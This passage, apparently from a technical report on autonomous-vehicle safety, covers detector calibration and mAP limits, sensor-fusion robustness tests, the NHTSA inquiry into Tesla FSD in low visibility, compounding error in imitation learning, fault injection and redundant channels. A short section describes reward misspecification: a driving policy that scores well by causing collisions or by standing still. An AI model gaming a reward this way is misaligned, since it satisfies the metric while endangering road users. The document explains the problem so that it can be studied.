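A low calibration error can be misleading. If a detector gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.9, and 95% of the 800 daytime boxes but only 70% of the 200 night-time boxes are correct, then 90% are correct overall. The calibration error is zero even though the detector is badly overconfident at night. The formula also leaves out any pedestrian for whom the detector produced no box. Testers therefore need to calculate the error separately for night, rain and other conditions, and to count missed objects. Even then,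 a detector that is well calibrated on the test data may be poorly calibrated under distribution shift, which is why some vehicles also carry monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs while driving.

### What average accuracy hides

Researchers usually rank detectors by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that match real objects, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Lowering the score threshold generally raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class by averaging precision over a range of recall levels, and mAP is the mean over all classes. The standard calculation for KITTI, an older driving dataset, uses 40 recall levels, according to *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

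Mean average precision (mAP) is a reasonable way to compare two networks, but a poor measure of safety. nuScenes weights its ten classes equally, so a detector that gains five points on traffic cones and loses five on pedestrians keeps the same mAP. Within a class, a pedestrian in front of the vehicle counts as much as one walking away behind it. nuScenes also averages the score over several limits on the distance between the detected and true centres. The loosest limit is 4 metres, so a pedestrian placed 3 metres from their true position can still count as found.

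The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) corrects some of this. As *SARFusion* (2026) explains, it also reflects errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes, such as whether a car is parked or moving. But half of the score still comes from mAP, and the other half covers only objects the detector found.

Neither score shows whether misses come singly or in long runs. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them. Successive frames are nearly identical, so the cause of a miss, such as an unusual coat or low sun, may persist. If it persists for a whole second, the probability of missing her in all ten frames is 1%, and a vehicle that met 100 pedestrians a day would fail to see one of them for a full second each day, on average. If every frame were instead an independent trial, the probability would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, and a fleet of a million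 such vehicles would have this failure about once in 2.7 billion years.

If a detector misses an object in 1% of frames, the probability of ten misses in a row is 10⁻²⁰ if misses are independent and 1% if one miss guarantees the next. The actual probability is usually between these values, and often close to 1%. For example, if a miss in one frame raises the chance of a miss in the next to 90%, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4%. Testers can measure this dependence directly by recording how long each run of misses lasts. That measurement would not have flagged the Tempe system, which kept tracking the woman until the crash.

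### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

A simple improvement is to count only objects the vehicle might hit, or to give more weight to urgent ones. A vehicle travelling at 14 metres per second has to brake at 4.9 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, but at only 1.2 m/s² for one 80 metres ahead. A measure weighted by required braking would treat failing to detect the nearer pedestrian as four times as serious, and would give hardly any weight to a missed cone behind a fence.

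Other measures compare what the vehicle would do with correct and incorrect perception. Testers run the planner once on the true objects and once on the detected ones. If the planner outputs probabilities for its possible actions, they can measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σₓ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of action x given the true objects and q(x) its probability given the detected ones. Suppose the planner would brake with 95% probability if it knew about a pedestrian, but with only 5% probability if the detector missed her. With braking and continuing as the only two actions, D is about 2.65. For a missed bicycle chained to a railing, both runs may give the same probabilities, and D is zero. An invented object that causes hard braking gets a high value as well.

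The result depends on the planner. If the planner ignores people on the pavement, missing them will appear harmless, even if a careful human driver would slow down. A missed pedestrian on the crossing will also appear harmless if the vehicle already has to brake for a red light. Developers have to repeat the measurement whenever they change the planner, and it makes sense to keep the ordinary counts of missed people as well.

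### Robustness tests and what sensor fusion recovers

Researchers often test detectors under distribution shift by altering recorded data, for example by adding artificial fog or snow, blurring images or removing lidar points. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C are versions of the KITTI and nuScenes datasets altered in this way. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* tests on both and lists 27 kinds of corruption. Other experiments use fewer, so the averages are not directly comparable.

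*MambaFusion* (2026) tests a detector that combines cameras and lidar on 20 corruptions from nuScenes-C. The detector's mAP fell from 74.9 on clean data to an average of 68.5 on corrupted data, a relative loss of about 8.5%. Under corruption, it scored 7.2 points higher than BEVFusion and 9.7 points higher than TransFusion, two earlier camera-lidar detectors.

MambaFusion lost most of its clean-data advantage over RoboFusion, a detector built for robustness, in simulated bad weather. It led by five points on clean data, but by only 1.7 points in rain and 0.8 in strong sunlight, and it trailed by 0.5 in fog and 1.9 in snow. *MambaFusion* gives the average weather gain as 0.5 points, although these four differences average almost zero.

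Fusing lidar and camera data can recover much of the lost accuracy when one sensor fails, but the two sensors are not interchangeable. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) trained several detectors on clean nuScenes data and tested them on corrupted data. All of them lost noticeably more accuracy when the lidar data deteriorated than when the camera images did. This is plausible because lidar measures distance directly, while a detector with failing lidar has to estimate it from the camera images.

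Results for fused detectors depend on whether an experiment degrades one sensor or both. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) adds a correction module to existing fused detectors and tests it with eight corruptions at three severities. Its single-sensor tests corrupt all six cameras while the lidar data stay clean, or the reverse. These tests resemble mud on the lenses or a faulty lidar, but real snow affects both sensors. *MambaFusion* attributes its poor result in snow to the degradation of both sensors, which left neither able to supply what the other had lost. To cover such conditions, *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network* includes tests in which heavy fog, snow or motion blur affects cameras and lidar together.

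Developers can also have the software adjust how much it relies on each sensor. SARFusion produces three sets of detections, from the cameras, the lidar and the two combined, and a learned component weights them according to the scene. This may keep a blinded camera from degrading detections when the lidar data is good, but it adds another network that can make errors in unfamiliar scenes.

All these results come from the detectors' developers, who had an incentive to choose favorable tests. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network* points out that some recent detectors were also trained on the corruptions used to test them, so those tests show little about how they handle unexpected ones. The corruptions are also artificial. Researchers generally score each frame separately, so even a small fall in mAP may hide the fact that a detector missed a pedestrian for several seconds. Mathematical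 proofs of robustness exist, but they mostly cover much smaller changes to an image than a snowstorm makes.

### The Tesla visibility inquiry

The largest current investigation of perception in poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a camera-only driver-assistance system. A human must watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

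In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. This is related to overconfidence, since a driver who gets no warning has reason to think that the system can still detect what is ahead.

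The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA (2026) will assess whether FSD alerts drivers "with sufficient time to respond". On 2 July, NHTSA asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise an obstruction and warn the driver (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency excluded ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with. It also asked about a Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception.

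Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk defending Tesla's reliance on cameras. He said that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio) and that humans also drive with eyes and a neural network. A noisy second sensor can make perception worse. But careful human drivers usually notice when the sun blinds them and slow down, and the dispute is over whether Tesla's system can do the same. Jalopnik counters that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar, which seems to overstate lidar's reliability, given the losses in simulated fog and snow.

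Tesla began developing an update to its visibility detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. It told the agency that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. Tesla has also said publicly that a technique it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. NHTSA wrote in March that it did not know when Tesla had deployed that technique or in which vehicles, and it asked for test results in its July letter.

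NHTSA cannot calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes without knowing how far the cars drove with FSD in poor visibility. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not broken down by visibility. Tesla also reported limitations in its data and in how it labelled crash records, and NHTSA believes these could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us" (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on 13 October 2026, still described the inquiry as an engineering analysis. The driver in that crash reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active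 or that poor visibility played a part. NHTSA must complete the engineering analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026).

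## How learned planning and control fail

A vehicle can detect an obstacle correctly and still drive into it. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested driving models on simulated roads with unusual obstacles. One model, TransFuser++, detected a vehicle blocking the road but planned to continue at full speed, and crashed. A neural network that chooses the path and speed can fail on unfamiliar scenes, just as one used for perception can. Planning has an additional problem because each decision changes the network's next input.

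### Learning from examples and from rewards

In imitation learning, engineers record an expert driver and train a network to reproduce the expert's driving. The expert is a human or, in simulation, often a program that reads the exact positions of everything on the road. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts with a network of this kind, called a vision-language-action model. It receives a camera image, the vehicle's speed, directions and a text prompt. It outputs one list of points for the path and another for the vehicle's intended positions at successive moments, which set its speed. Training reduces the distance between these points and the expert's. Shi and colleagues used about 3.1 million examples, at four per second, or about 215 hours of driving.

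A conventional controller usually turns the planned points into steering, throttle and brake commands. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) uses one controller to steer along the path and another to reach the chosen speed. Both resemble the cruise-control formula described earlier, with an extra term for how fast the error is changing. Engineers can analyse these controllers with standard methods, but even a stable controller will follow a bad path if the planner produces one.

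A recording of a driver shows only one of several acceptable responses to a scene. If half of the recorded drivers stop at an amber light and half continue at 50 km/h, a network that minimises its average squared error may learn to average the two and cross at 25 km/h.

In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator, a formula scores what happens, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Shi and colleagues apply this after imitation, using a small additional network that corrects the planned path and speed. The reward at each step is

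r = C · (p₁ · p₂ · …) − P,

where C measures progress along the route, each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for a lesser infraction, and P is the penalty for a serious event, such as a collision, that ends the run. Training took about six days and 100 million samples from 64 simulators.

### How small errors grow

In most recordings, the expert keeps the car near the middle of its lane. If a network makes a small steering error, the car reaches a position or angle that is rare in those recordings, so the network's next output is more likely to be wrong too. Researchers call this compounding error. The cruise-control formula gives a correction for any speed error, but an imitation network has to learn corrections from examples, and recordings of good drivers contain few of them.

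Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested a model called garage at junctions. They measured how often it planned to leave a 1-metre corridor around the human driver's path within two seconds. It did so in 2–3% of frames when it started from positions on that path, and in 12% when it drove by itself.

The researchers also rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to junctions that three models otherwise got through. On each model's weaker side, this caused failures in 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm caused only one failure in 176 runs. Uncorrected, a 4° heading error moves a car about a metre sideways over 15 metres. When the researchers corrected the plans in failed turns by the car's heading error, typically less than 2°, about half of those turns succeeded.

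Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad compounding can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and ε the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert encounters. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

cost of network ≤ cost of expert + εT².

The square appears because the network has T chances to make its first mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps. Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second during a ten-second turn, so T = 100, and ε = 0.001. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number of bad steps would be 0.1. The bound allows up to 10. If the first mistake also spoils every later step, the expected number is 4.9. Doubling the turn to 20 seconds raises it to 18.8, almost four times as many.

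The remedy in Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, is to collect corrections in the situations that the network itself gets into. Their method, DAgger, first trains a network on the expert's driving. The network then drives, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the developers add these examples to the data and retrain. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting networks satisfies

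cost of network ≤ cost of expert + u·T·ε′ + a constant.

Here ε′ is the lowest error rate a single network could achieve across all the situations visited, and u is the most extra cost one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within about five steps, u is about 5. With ε′ = 0.001, the middle term is then 0.5 for the 10-second turn and 1.0 for the 20-second one, growing in proportion to T.

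If a mistake puts the car in a ditch, even the expert cannot recover, so u can be as large as T and the growth is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method can avoid this, even one that can consult the expert. Steering may be harder still, because a steering angle can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially, even when the vehicle itself is stable. An error that grew by 10% per step would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The paper also finds that expert data covering a wide enough range of situations prevents this exponential growth.

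Gao and colleagues tested a version of DAgger on a lane-keeping model not designed for junctions. In the AlpaSim simulator, the model completed 19% of turns at first, 51% after training on human recordings, and 76% after further training that included corrections in situations it had reached by itself. Without those corrections, its completion rate was 9 to 15 percentage points lower in each of three simulators. Pushing the car off course and training the model on the recovery worked less well. The resulting model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a control, but on ordinary turns it did worse than the control in one simulator and no better in the other two.

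### Cues that work only in recordings

A network can imitate a driver closely without using what the driver saw. A car's motion over the next few seconds mostly continues its recent motion, so predicting that it will continue gives a small error. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a simple network that received only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best path predictions on nuScenes.

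If a driving recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 60 seconds, at ten frames a second, a network that copies the car's current speed as its prediction is right in about 599 of the 600 frames. It is wrong when the driver sets off, so if this network drove a car, the car would never leave the light.

The model that Gao and colleagues trained on pushes also learned a shortcut, relying more on the navigation route. In one of the simulators, that route lay metres away from the lane at corners. After this training, the model completed two of 12 turns there that it had previously driven cleanly. With an accurate route, it completed 11.

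Gerstenecker and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by pairing ordinary simulated routes with altered versions at the same locations, such as ones with animals in place of pedestrians. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the ordinary routes. The four strongest models all failed when a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the way, even though one of them had lidar. A rule-based driver's success rate fell by only 1.8%, but it read object positions from the simulator, and the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios.

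### Rewards, predictions and delays

Reinforcement learning optimises the reward formula as written, even if the formula is wrong. If a developer gives one point per 100 metres driven and deducts ten for a collision, a policy that gains more than a kilometre for each collision it causes scores better than one that waits.

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar flaw in the comfort score of Bench2Drive, a widely used simulated driving test. The score mostly measured how long a vehicle stood still, so using it as a reward would train vehicles to stop. Across eight models, the score's correlation with stationary time was 0.97.

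Reasonable measures of driving can rank the same models differently. In AlpaSim, reinforcement learning reduced the share of runs in which *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) left the road from 24% to 12%. The model caused close encounters in 11% of runs and had a progress score of 48%. Another model in the comparison scored 62% on progress, but it caused close encounters in 22% of runs and left the road in 19%.

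A planner also has to predict what other road users will do, including how they will respond to its own actions. If drivers let a merging car in 98% of the time, a planner that plans only for the most likely response will be wrong in one merge out of 50. A planner that assumes nobody will make room may wait at the end of the slip road indefinitely. Recordings provide limited information about these responses. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues train their speed planner with collision scores that check each possible speed against the recorded movements of other vehicles, although some of those drivers might have braked if the car had gone faster.

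A good plan can also arrive too late. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general-purpose AI models by having them drive a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course marked by cones, with a safety driver ready to brake. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command. GPT-6 Astra was the fastest, with a median of 4.9 seconds between its previous action and a new driving command. By then, the car had typically moved about 4 metres since the image used for that command was taken. At 50 km/h, a car covers 68 metres in 4.9 seconds. Claude Fable 5.1 was the slowest, at 22.2 seconds. Only Astra finished the course, on its second attempt.

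These models probably had no specific training for driving, but delay is also a problem for purpose-built ones. Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model, writes out its reasoning before it produces a trajectory. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies the reasoning as the main source of delay, followed by trajectory generation.

### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

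An open-loop test compares a network's plan with a recorded drive, without carrying out the plan. In a closed-loop test, the network drives a simulated route, so its errors can accumulate. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (a factor of 0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) gets a driving score of 42.

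Wang and colleagues compared published results for the same models on open-loop and closed-loop tests. Across seven models, the distance between the planned and recorded paths did not correlate significantly with the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. UniAD had the smallest path error but the second-lowest driving score. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop test, also checks each four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. Across eight models, its ranking agreed much better with Bench2Drive's (rank correlation 0.90).

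SafeDrive was one exception. It had the best collision score but came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute these lower rankings to penalties for driving too slowly. This is doubtful, because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately from the driving score.

A model with a good NAVSIM score may still have a basic weakness. Gao and colleagues tested four models whose NAVSIM plans succeeded in 86–95% of turns. When the models drove the turns in closed-loop simulators, they completed only 9–68%, even under a more lenient rule for success. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore recommends at least one test based on real recordings and one in which simulated traffic reacts to the vehicle.

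### Closed-loop results from 2026

On Bench2Drive, the success rate is the share of routes completed without an infraction. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists rates between 40% and 58% for several vision-language-action models, and other models have since passed 70%. The table gives results from several simulators. "Off road" and "collision" are shares of all scored runs or turns, and "collision" includes only those where the model was at fault.

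| Test | Model | Success | Off road | Collision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive: 220 routes of about 150 m | CLEAR | 69.5% | not separated | not separated | Shi and colleagues |
| CARLA longest6 v2: 36 routes of 1–2 km | CLEAR | 25% | not separated | not separated | Shi and colleagues |
| Fail2Drive: altered routes averaging 219 m | TransFuser++ | 61.1% (78.5% unaltered) | not separated | not separated | Gerstenecker and colleagues |
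| AlpaSim: 57 turns | Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 8% | 2% | Gao and colleagues |
| Odyssey: 113 turns | garage | 41% | 26% | 5% | Gao and colleagues |
| HUGSIM: 99 turns from 8 starts each | WA-JEPA | 68% | 6% | 3% | Gao and colleagues |

CLEAR's lower success rate on the longer routes is expected, because they contain between 5 and 21 hazards each, whereas each Bench2Drive route contains one. If the outcomes are independent, a model with a 69.5% chance of passing each hazard has a 16% chance of passing five in a row. None of the other models that Shi and colleagues list for the longer routes, including their own versions trained only by imitation, completed any of them successfully.

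Some of these figures probably overstate performance. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a 72% success rate on Bench2Drive, but notes that models see the test towns during training. Gao and colleagues found that models completed 64% of turns on average in the simulator their developers had used, and 36% in the other two. Results also depend on the controller that follows a model's plans. When Gao and colleagues changed the controller for their own model on Odyssey, the model completed half as many turns.

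The recorded human drives passed 88–100% of the same turns, so the turns were feasible. None of these results gives a failure rate for a robotaxi on the road, because the tests contain far more hazards or difficult turns than ordinary driving, a simulator may misrepresent the real world, and an operating vehicle may have rule-based limits on its planned motion.

### The dispute over end-to-end designs

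Supporters of end-to-end designs argue that a modular system discards information at every interface. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues write that separate modules make it harder for a system to recover from perception errors. If a detector scores a pedestrian just below its threshold, the planner receives no information about her. A network trained as a whole could learn to slow down in response to such a weak signal. The Tempe collision supports this argument, since Uber's hand-written rules discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time her classification changed.

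But the Tempe crash is also good evidence for critics of end-to-end networks, because investigators could find that flaw only from the car's record of each classification and predicted path. Salay and colleagues had warned in 2017 that end-to-end networks lack separate components that engineers can specify and test. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied why turns failed. By rotating cars and correcting plans, they traced the failures to heading errors of a few degrees, but they could not determine what in the models left those errors uncorrected.

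Many developers try to give engineers some intermediate outputs to inspect. TransFuser++ outputs the objects it detects along with its plan, which showed that it had detected the vehicle it hit but not why it kept going. Alpamayo outputs written reasoning, but an engineer can use it to locate a fault only if the trajectory depends on that reasoning. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues make the inspectable output part of the decision. Their planner gives each possible speed separate safety scores for collisions, traffic lights and stop signs, and rejects speeds that score too low. An engineer can then trace a bad choice of speed to a particular score, although a network still produces the scores and can get them wrong.

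Performance results do not settle the dispute. Gao and colleagues cite a test of 28 kinds of dangerous event in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. The result counts against learned planning only if the rule-based planner also had to perceive the scene through sensors. It is also weak evidence about modular designs in general, since a modular system can contain a learned planner. A fair comparison would give both designs the same sensors, training data and routes. There is clearer evidence that faults are easier to locate in designs whose intermediate outputs determine what the vehicle does.

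## Hardware faults and redundant channels

A well-trained network can still steer badly if the computer running it corrupts a number. Engineers have long dealt with such hardware faults by adding spare hardware, which works because two chips rarely fail at the same moment. Adding a second neural network helps much less, because the two networks often make mistakes at the same time.

### From a flipped bit to the steering wheel

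Computers commonly store each of a network's weights as 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. Suppose a particle of cosmic radiation flips one bit of a weight of 0.5. If it flips the last of the digit bits, the weight becomes 0.50000006, which makes no practical difference. If it flips the sign bit, the weight becomes −0.5. If it flips the top bit of the exponent, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and its products are far larger than any ordinary numbers added to them.

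A bit flip in a weight affects every camera frame until the computer reloads the weight, while a flip in an intermediate result may affect only one frame. Circuits can also wear out, and a multiplier with one bit permanently stuck can corrupt every calculation that passes through it.

Most of these errors have no effect on the vehicle, and engineers call them masked. Many networks replace negative values with zero, so an error that turns −2 into −50 disappears at the next step. If an error lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.90 to 0.85 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector still reports her. But a larger error can make the detector miss her, or shift the estimated lane centre and produce a wrong steering command. Such errors are dangerous because the program keeps running and its output looks normal. A crash is easier to handle because a second computer can detect that the outputs have stopped.

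### Fault injection and the TIARA study

Engineers study these effects by fault injection, deliberately corrupting numbers and recording what happens. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier tools for whole driving systems. AVFI injected faults into sensor inputs, networks and other components in the CARLA simulator, and DriveFI searched for the faults that most reduced safety. Computing time has been the main obstacle, because a network has millions of weights and each simulated drive takes many seconds.

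Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, reduce the number of faults that need full simulation with a two-step method called TIARA. They tested YoloP, a network that finds vehicles, drivable road and lane lines in camera images, in nine scenarios. These were a straight road, a winding road and a road on which another vehicle cuts in, each in daylight, at night and in rain. They first flipped the most significant bit of each of the network's 7.94 million weights in turn and measured how far the estimated lane centre moved in three still images per scenario. They then simulated the whole car for 23 seconds with each of the 1,000 most harmful faults for each scenario.

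Faults in 19 of the network's layers never moved the lane centre, partly because some of those layers serve other tasks. In the other layers, the largest shift was 4 cm on the straight road, 50 cm on the winding road and 1.3 metres when another vehicle cut in.

The simulated car first used lane centring at 12 km/h. At night, with another vehicle cutting in, about 60% of the selected faults turned the steering wheel by more than 1.5 radians (86°), compared with a maximum of 0.05 radians without a fault. The car still rarely left its lane, doing so in two cases in daylight, three at night and nine in rain. Hegde and colleagues credit the steering controller, which kept correcting the car's path. The low speed probably helped too, and they expect more failures at higher speeds.

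They also tested emergency lane keeping, which steers a drifting car back when it comes within half a metre of the lane edge. At 60 km/h, two of the high-impact faults made the car leave its lane, and none of the low-impact faults did.

Hegde and colleagues report that 0.2% to 0.9% of the faults they had selected as the worst caused critical failures. At one point they describe this as a share of all possible faults, but that share is presumably much smaller. The failure rate also depends on how often faults occur. If a bit flip occurred once in 10,000 hours and one flip in 1,000 made the car leave its lane, the car would leave its lane once in 10 million hours.

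The two steps took about 6,650 hours of computing. Hegde and colleagues estimate that simulating a drive for every fault would take between 264,000 and 288,000 hours, so they report a saving of up to 43.2-fold. Most engineers would test a random sample of faults instead. Compared with random sampling, TIARA found slightly more critical faults but reduced the time by only about 41%.

The researchers repeated ten of the fault tests with YoloP running on an embedded computer and the controller on a separate real-time machine. The car left its lane in the same number of cases as in the simulation. This supports the simulation, but the faults were still software changes to single weights, whereas a damaged circuit may corrupt many values in a pattern. Munir (2026) tried several such patterns on the same network in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*,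 and found that corrupting a whole row of weights did significantly more damage than corrupting a single point, and that lane lines were the most sensitive output.

### Protecting the computer, brakes and steering

Error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit before the network uses it. A common design adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the combination of failed checks shows which one, and the memory flips it back. If two bits flip, the memory detects the error but cannot repair it.

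Error-correcting memory does not protect the arithmetic circuits. Designers can protect these with lockstep processors, in which two cores execute the same instructions and a comparator checks that their outputs match. A mismatch reveals a fault but not which core is wrong, so the pair usually has to stop or restart. With three cores, a majority vote can identify the faulty one and the computer can keep running.

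Duplicating a large neural-network processor is expensive. Ranjbar and colleagues argue that protecting each layer of hardware and software separately uses too much power and chip area and takes too much time for most embedded systems, and that designers should spread the protection across layers. Fault injection can show which parts most need protection. In YoloP, Hegde and colleagues would first protect the final network layers, which produce the lane lines.

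How a vehicle should respond to a detected fault depends on whether it can do without the faulty part. A fail-safe design switches to a harmless state. If electric power steering fails in an ordinary car, the motor can switch off and the driver can still steer with more effort. A driverless car at 100 km/h has nobody to do this. Even if it brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 5.6 seconds and 77 metres to stop, and it must steer throughout. Its steering must therefore be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault, perhaps with less force, until the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition.

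A car with redundant channels has two power supplies, two ways of applying the brakes and a steering motor with two sets of windings, each with its own electronics. The car also has to test each spare regularly. Suppose the main and spare steering channels each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the car tests the spare only every 1,000 hours, there is on average about a 5% chance that the spare has already failed when the car needs it. The car then loses all steering about once in 200,000 hours. If it tests the spare every 10 hours, it loses all steering about once in 20 million hours.

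### When both channels fail together

These figures assume that the two channels fail independently. Suppose each channel has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing during a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸. Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared connector. Then

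P(both fail) ≈ β·p + ((1 − β)·p)².

If each channel fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ and a fraction β = 0.1 of failures have a common cause, the probability of losing both channels is 10⁻⁵ from common causes and about 8 × 10⁻⁹ from independent failures. The pair is therefore only about ten times as reliable as one channel, instead of the 10,000 times it would be if all failures were independent. To keep the common-cause probability down to 10⁻⁸, no more than one failure in 10,000 may have a common cause.

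Two copies of the same network that receive the same image make the same learned mistakes, so β, the fraction of failures common to both channels, is close to 1 for these mistakes. If the network fails to recognise a woman lying in the road, both copies miss her. Their outputs match, so a lockstep comparator correctly reports no hardware fault, because both processors did the arithmetic without error.

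An old way to avoid shared mistakes in software is to have separate teams write programs for the same specification. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million test cases.

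Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and in two cases eight failed together. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers who had never spoken to each other made mistakes on the same ones. A second version of a program can still help, since most failures affected only one program, but the experiment showed that engineers cannot calculate the benefit by multiplying failure rates.

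### Different networks and different sensors

Neural networks have the same problem. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or small photographs, and measured the correlation ρ between their errors. For two equally reliable channels with rare failures,

P(both fail) ≈ ρ·p + p²,

so ρ has almost the same effect as β. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Separate training images reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while changing the networks' architecture made almost no difference. With separate images and different architectures, each network misread about 10% of the letters. Independent networks would both be wrong on about 1.1% of letters, but a correlation of 0.58 makes it about 6.5%.

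Gottschalk and colleagues could train networks to have uncorrelated errors, but this made the individual networks less accurate. Their tasks were far simpler than driving, and their networks failed far more often than a vehicle could tolerate, so the numbers may not apply to rare failures.

Using different sensors seems to help more. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one camera detector and one lidar detector on the same nuScenes scenes and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The camera detector missed 53.6% and the lidar detector 39.8%, and many of the missed objects were far away. If the misses were independent, 21.3% of the objects would have been missed by both detectors, but 31.2% were, a correlation of about 0.40. Part of this correlation arises because distant objects are hard for both sensors.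 Within 10 metres, 5.2% were missed by both, compared with 2.9% under independence, and the correlation falls to about 0.16.

Even 0.16 is far too high to justify multiplying failure rates. But these were research detectors, and Cao and colleagues counted misses in single frames, including misses of objects that posed no danger. A production system could do better or worse.

Sensors of different types can also share faults outside the networks. A wrong clock signal can cause every sensor that uses it to report a moving car in the wrong place. Possenti and colleagues include calibration faults, software faults and combinations of faults in their classification, and note that most public datasets of difficult driving conditions cover mainly weather.

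*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes combining several different perception networks with a voter and adding a fallback channel that uses no AI. The voter can reject an object that only one network detects, but it cannot add a pedestrian that every network misses. The fallback channel might detect that pedestrian, unless its hand-written rules also fail on the same scene.

### Mobileye's two subsystems

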